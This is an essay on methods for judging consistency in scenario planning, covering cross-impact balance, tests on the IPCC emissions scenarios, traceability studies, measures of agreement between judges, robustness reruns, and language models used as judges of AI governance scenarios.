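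Accelerating Change, one of the four scenarios, partly departs from the pattern because blocs of nations compete for dominance in AI while governance and safety standards improve. The researchers remark that scenarios like theirs seldom include such combinations. Participants might have found more of them if they had judged the pairs directly.

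## How far can the consistency judgements be trusted?

Formal consistency methods could make scenarios more traceable, more accurate, or both. A scenario set is traceable if an outsider can follow how the group got from its assumptions to its scenarios. It is accurate if the group kept the futures that could happen and dropped only those that could not. There is reasonable evidence on traceability, at least for readers who know the method, but very little on accuracy, partly because nobody can check a scenario for 2040 yet.

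### A test on the IPCC's emissions scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. They form four families (A1, A2, B1 and B2), each with its own storyline about population, the economy and technology. Six of the 40 illustrate the whole set, and the IPCC's *Working Group III* report on mitigation describes these six as equally sound.

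In the A1 storyline, regions grow more alike and quickly adopt efficient technologies, while in A2 they rely on themselves. The IPCC divides A1 into three groups by energy source: fossil fuels (A1FI), non-fossil sources (A1T) or a balance of the two (A1B). It created A1FI by merging two groups, one based on coal and one on unconventional oil and gas, while approving its summary for policymakers.

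*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) tested whether the storylines that the IPCC's writers had developed through expert discussion were equally consistent. Schweizer and Kriegler reconstructed the storylines' assumptions about how their elements influence each other, then scored the storylines using cross-impact balance (CIB). They also scored a very large number of other combinations of the same elements to see which scenarios the writers might have found with a formal method.

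The four main storylines varied widely in consistency. The set also contained too few highly carbon-intensive futures, and several fully consistent combinations had no scenario. In an earlier account of the work, *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer adds that the carbon-intensive futures stayed consistent when individual judgements changed. Some of them might have had higher emissions than anything the IPCC had discussed.

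A1T, the group with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, became much more consistent when Schweizer gave global environmental policy a stronger influence on the energy system. Its original score may therefore reflect the judgements in the matrix more than the plausibility of that future. Schweizer recommends making energy and emissions policy explicit variables.

Schweizer also suggests that the analysis "anticipated" observations that emissions were tracking the IPCC's highest rates. But the cited studies date from 2006 to 2008, before the fellowship report, so this was not a forecast that later came true. Growth in global emissions slowed in the 2010s, but that is not a good reason to reject the method either, since the scenarios run to 2100. The test is better evidence that a careful expert group can overlook futures that fit its own assumptions.

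### Does objectivity make the judgements correct?

*Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* (Lloyd and Schweizer, 2014) distinguishes seven meanings of "objective" and argues on philosophical grounds that CIB is more objective than intuitive methods. According to Weimer-Jehle and colleagues, part of the argument is that a computer checks the combinations, so experts no longer have to test whole futures in their heads. Other people can also inspect, repeat and revise the analysis.

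Lloyd and Schweizer consider the objection that some of the seven meanings do not suit scenario work. They conclude that all seven apply to scenarios used in climate assessments, because those assessments study a climate system that exists independently of the people studying it.

Anyone who runs CIB on the same completed matrix of governance scores will get the same consistent combinations, but another group might have entered different scores. This repeatability also doesn't show that the scores are accurate. The argument that the scores describe a system independent of people's beliefs is weaker for AI governance, because whether rivals sign a treaty depends partly on what their governments believe about treaties.

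In *Telling better stories*, a comment on the emissions test, Kemp-Benedict expects CIB to be useful for climate scenarios, especially alongside techniques that ensure diversity. But Kemp-Benedict also warns that the worldviews of the people filling in the matrix influence the results and that CIB's formalism can hide this. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues quote this warning.

### Who can follow the reasoning?

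Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, studied two projects that combined CIB with computer models. One was a demonstration for Germany's environment agency that looked ahead to 2030, and the other developed water scenarios for Lima in 2040. Kosow observed both projects, analysed their documents, drew on 32 interviews and rated traceability on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high).

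| What someone might want to trace | Method experts inside the project | Outsiders and non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Which future developments the team considered | 5 | 5 |
| How those developments influence each other | 6 | 2 |
| How the team put each scenario together | 6 | 3 |
| Why the team chose this set of scenarios | 3 (Germany), 1 (Lima) | Not traceable |

The first three rows were the same in both projects. Everyone could see what the team had considered, but only people who knew CIB could follow the rest. Even members of the scenario groups gained only a rough understanding of the method, and the finished storylines hid the assumed influences again. A group working on AI governance should therefore publish its matrix and the reasons behind it alongside the storylines, and include one combination worked through by hand.

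Kosow also rated the scenarios' internal consistency at 6 out of 6 in the German project and 5 in Lima. These ratings were almost guaranteed, because Kosow judged consistency by CIB's own rule, which the teams had used to select the scenarios. The Lima team lost a point because it abandoned the CIB structure in one of its four scenarios to keep the group's support. Kosow rated the match between the Lima team's CIB matrix and its water model at only 2.

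The study has other limits. It covers two exploratory cases, neither of which included an intuitive method for comparison, and Kosow works at the Stuttgart centre that maintains the CIB software. Most participants cared little about traceability or consistency as such. Many did care whether the scenarios agreed with current knowledge, which Kosow had deliberately left out of the definition of consistency to avoid restricting which futures could be considered.

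*The best of both worlds* (Kosow, 2016), a thesis on the same two projects, identifies some unwelcome side effects. In Lima, CIB took control away from the modellers and the scenario group. The German case showed that trying to save effort on the matrix risks several kinds of bias.

### What a test of accuracy would need

Kosow treats consistency as a substitute for empirical validation, which isn't possible for scenarios because they aren't predictions. That is reasonable for a single scenario. But an X marks a pair as impossible, which is a claim about the world that events can prove wrong.

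Researchers could collect old consistency assessments whose target dates have passed and count how often the actual outcome was among the combinations the group had kept. They would then need to compare that count with what chance would produce. If groups typically kept 81% of their combinations, the share left after the two illustrative exclusions in the governance box, about 16 of 20 outcomes would be among them by chance. If groups kept only 5%, chance would account for one outcome in 20, so finding ten would suggest real knowledge, although the groups would have judged the other ten impossible.

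Neither the emissions test nor Kosow's case studies did this. Until someone does, a group can at least look for the likely sources of error in its own judgements.

### Where errors come from

Errors caused by unclear definitions are probably the easiest to fix. Suppose one judge takes "binding coordination" to mean a treaty in legal force, and another takes it to mean a treaty that states obey. The first judge marks it as consistent with weak domestic capacity and the second marks it as inconsistent, though they may agree about how states behave. Before scoring, judges could each classify a few real cases, such as Somalia's ratification of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and compare answers.

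Small panels are a problem because one person's mistake can decide a cell. Adding experts helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each expert's score is typically off by one point, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The average of n scores is then typically off by

√(r + (1 − r)/n).

If the experts' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging five experts reduces the error to 0.45 points and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.10. If r is 0.3, five experts reduce it to 0.66 and 100 only to 0.55. Adding experts therefore can't correct an assumption that most of them share. Five specialists from Washington may all misjudge the Chinese government in the same way, and adding one specialist from Beijing would probably help more than adding 95 more from Washington.

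The order and wording of the questions may also affect the judgements. Someone who has just marked three pairs as impossible may judge the fourth more strictly, or more leniently to compensate. A facilitator who asks "When could these coexist?" will probably get fewer X marks than one who asks "What would stop them?" Groups can also react differently to the same method. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues mention a project in which one expert group adapted to CIB easily and another was reluctant. To check for such effects, half of the judges could judge the cells in reverse order, and two facilitators could each lead half of the panel.

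A reasonable judgement can go out of date. For example, the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 undercut the main reason for excluding the combination of strong capacity and intense rivalry. Each empirical X should therefore have a review date and a note of what event would overturn it.

### Measuring agreement between judges

When judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong or has read the question differently, but they can also agree and all be wrong. The percentage of cells on which they agree can be misleading, because most cells in a consistency assessment are usually open.

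Suppose two judges each mark three of the governance box's 27 cells with an X, and only one of those cells is the same. They agree on that cell and on the 22 that both left open, or 85% of the box. But they agree on only one of the five cells that either judge wanted to exclude.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

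Two judges who each placed three X marks at random would agree on about 80% of the cells. Kappa is therefore (0.852 − 0.802) / (1 − 0.802) = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For graded scores such as −3 to +3, a weighted version of kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

The same caution applies to the Cascade Institute's experiment with its model of global crises, in which Claude's scores were identical to the team's in 40% of cases. If both had independently entered 0 in 60% of the cells, they would have matched on 36% of all cells through zeros alone. The 60% is hypothetical, but a reader needs the actual percentage of zeros to interpret the 40%.

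When agreement is low, dissenting worldviews can be analysed separately, as in a study that Weimer-Jehle and colleagues point to. This keeps the disagreement visible instead of forcing a consensus.

### A practical robustness check

Each judge should first score every cell alone and write down a reason. The group then compares scores and discusses the cells where they differ, but only to clear up misunderstandings about definitions or facts. If disagreements remain, the group reruns the analysis with the alternative judgements.

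In cross-consistency assessment, testing how disputed judgements affect the solution space takes a few minutes. Suppose judges dispute both illustrative exclusions in the governance box. One rules out weak capacity with binding coordination, and the other rules out binding coordination with intense rivalry. The group can apply both, either one or neither, which gives four versions of the solution space. Of the 27 combinations, 22 survive in all four versions and four survive in two. The remaining combination, weak capacity with binding coordination and intense rivalry, survives only when the group drops both exclusions.

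CIB needs more reruns because its scores interact. In the simplified governance matrix, suppose one or more judges would change four of the scores:

- intense rivalry's effect on strong capacity, from −1 to +1
- no coordination's effect on strong capacity, from 0 to −2
- intense rivalry's effect on binding coordination, from −2 to −1
- binding coordination's effect on managed rivalry, from +1 to 0

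Changing one score at a time gives five runs, including the original. Trying every mixture of original and alternative scores gives 2⁴ = 16.

| Combination | Survives when one score changes at a time | Survives across all mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Strong capacity, binding coordination, managed rivalry | 5 of 5 | 16 of 16 |
| Weak capacity, no coordination, intense rivalry | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |
| Strong capacity, no coordination, intense rivalry | 1 of 5 | 4 of 16 |
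| Strong capacity, binding coordination, intense rivalry | 0 of 5 | 4 of 16 |
| The other four combinations | 0 of 5 | 0 of 16 |

Changing one score at a time misses the combination of strong capacity, binding coordination and intense rivalry, which resembles the Cold War missile treaty. This combination survives only if intense rivalry is scored as less of an obstacle to a treaty and the treaty is also scored as doing nothing to calm the rivalry. Each change is small, and a judge with the Cold War in mind might well make both.

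These counts give every mixture equal weight, including some that no judge believes, so they are not probabilities. The group should therefore also run each judge's complete matrix separately. Even a combination that survives all 16 runs may depend on a score that every judge got wrong.

The check matters more when a group uses CIB early in a project. In *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*, Song, Zhang and Lu suggest screening scenarios with CIB before quantitative modelling, because energy models often combine technological, political and social assumptions without checking that they fit together. This could keep modellers from working on contradictory scenarios. But nobody will model a future that the screening wrongly removes, so combinations that pass in even a few runs are worth re-examining.

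### Language models as judges

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used Anthropic's language model Claude to help judge consistency. They were developing scenarios for Earth in 1,000 years, as a guide to what signs of technology astronomers might look for on other planets. They built one morphological box for society and another for technology, and Claude made a first assessment of each pair of values, with short arguments for and against consistency. The researchers then reviewed and corrected its work, and settled on scores from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency).

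| Box | Combinations | Pairs judged | Scores kept | Pairs dropped | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 16 | 20 | 2 and 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Technology | 360 | 113 | 3 only | 50 | 11 |

The result depended on the cut-offs as well as the judgements. A pair scored 2, for moderate consistency, stayed in the society box but would have been dropped from the technology box. Haqq-Misra and colleagues also removed pairs they considered unlikely, a judgement that is hard to make with confidence about the next thousand years. This eliminated every combination with no functioning global political order.

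They report that Claude saved them significant time but made some mistakes, though they give no figure for either when describing the procedure. They reviewed Claude's assessments instead of first judging the pairs themselves, so it is hard to know how much its arguments influenced them. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024, so those mistakes are weak evidence of how often a current model would be wrong.

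A more capable language model won't necessarily make the judgements less vulnerable to persuasive arguments. People can already find a plausible argument for excluding almost any pair of values, and a model can generate one for every cell in seconds. A model may be more useful for challenging exclusions. For example, a group could ask it for historical cases in which hostile powers kept a binding agreement, then verify those cases independently.

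Asking one model the same question many times is no substitute for a varied panel. If the errors in its answers have a correlation of 0.9, averaging 100 answers only reduces a typical error from one point to 0.95. Models from different developers may differ more, though they learn from much of the same text. Using models to judge AI governance may also create a conflict of interest, because the group would be asking AI companies' products how well governments can control AI companies.

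A group that wants to measure a model's contribution to the governance box should have its judges score all 27 pairs before they see any machine output. The model then scores the same pairs several times, with the order of the values reversed in half of the runs. The judges read the model's arguments and may revise their scores, while someone records each change and why it was made. The group can then calculate how closely the model agrees with the judges, how stable its answers are, and how often its arguments lead a judge to revise a score. To find out whether those revisions were improvements, the group would need cases with known outcomes, preferably from after the model's training data ends, so that the outcomes aren't in that data.
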